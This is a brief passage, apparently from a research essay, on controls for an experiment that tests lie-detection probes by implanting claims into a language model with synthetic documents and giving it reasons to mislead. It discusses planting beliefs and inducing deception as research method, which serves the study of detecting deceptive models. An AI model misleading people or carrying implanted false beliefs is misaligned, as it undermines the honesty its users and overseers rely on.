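Such an experiment needs several controls. The synthetic documents should not change the model's representation of public opinion. The model should sometimes have a reason to mislead rather than an instruction to do so, because a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting the instruction. Researchers should also implant true claims, as Slocum and colleagues did, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting traces of synthetic training.

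The claim about brains may be difficult to implant, because a modern model was trained on many corrections of it. Before using the altered copy to test a probe, researchers would have to confirm from the copy's behaviour that it believes the claim. Confirming this with the probe would assume that the probe works, which is what they are trying to test.
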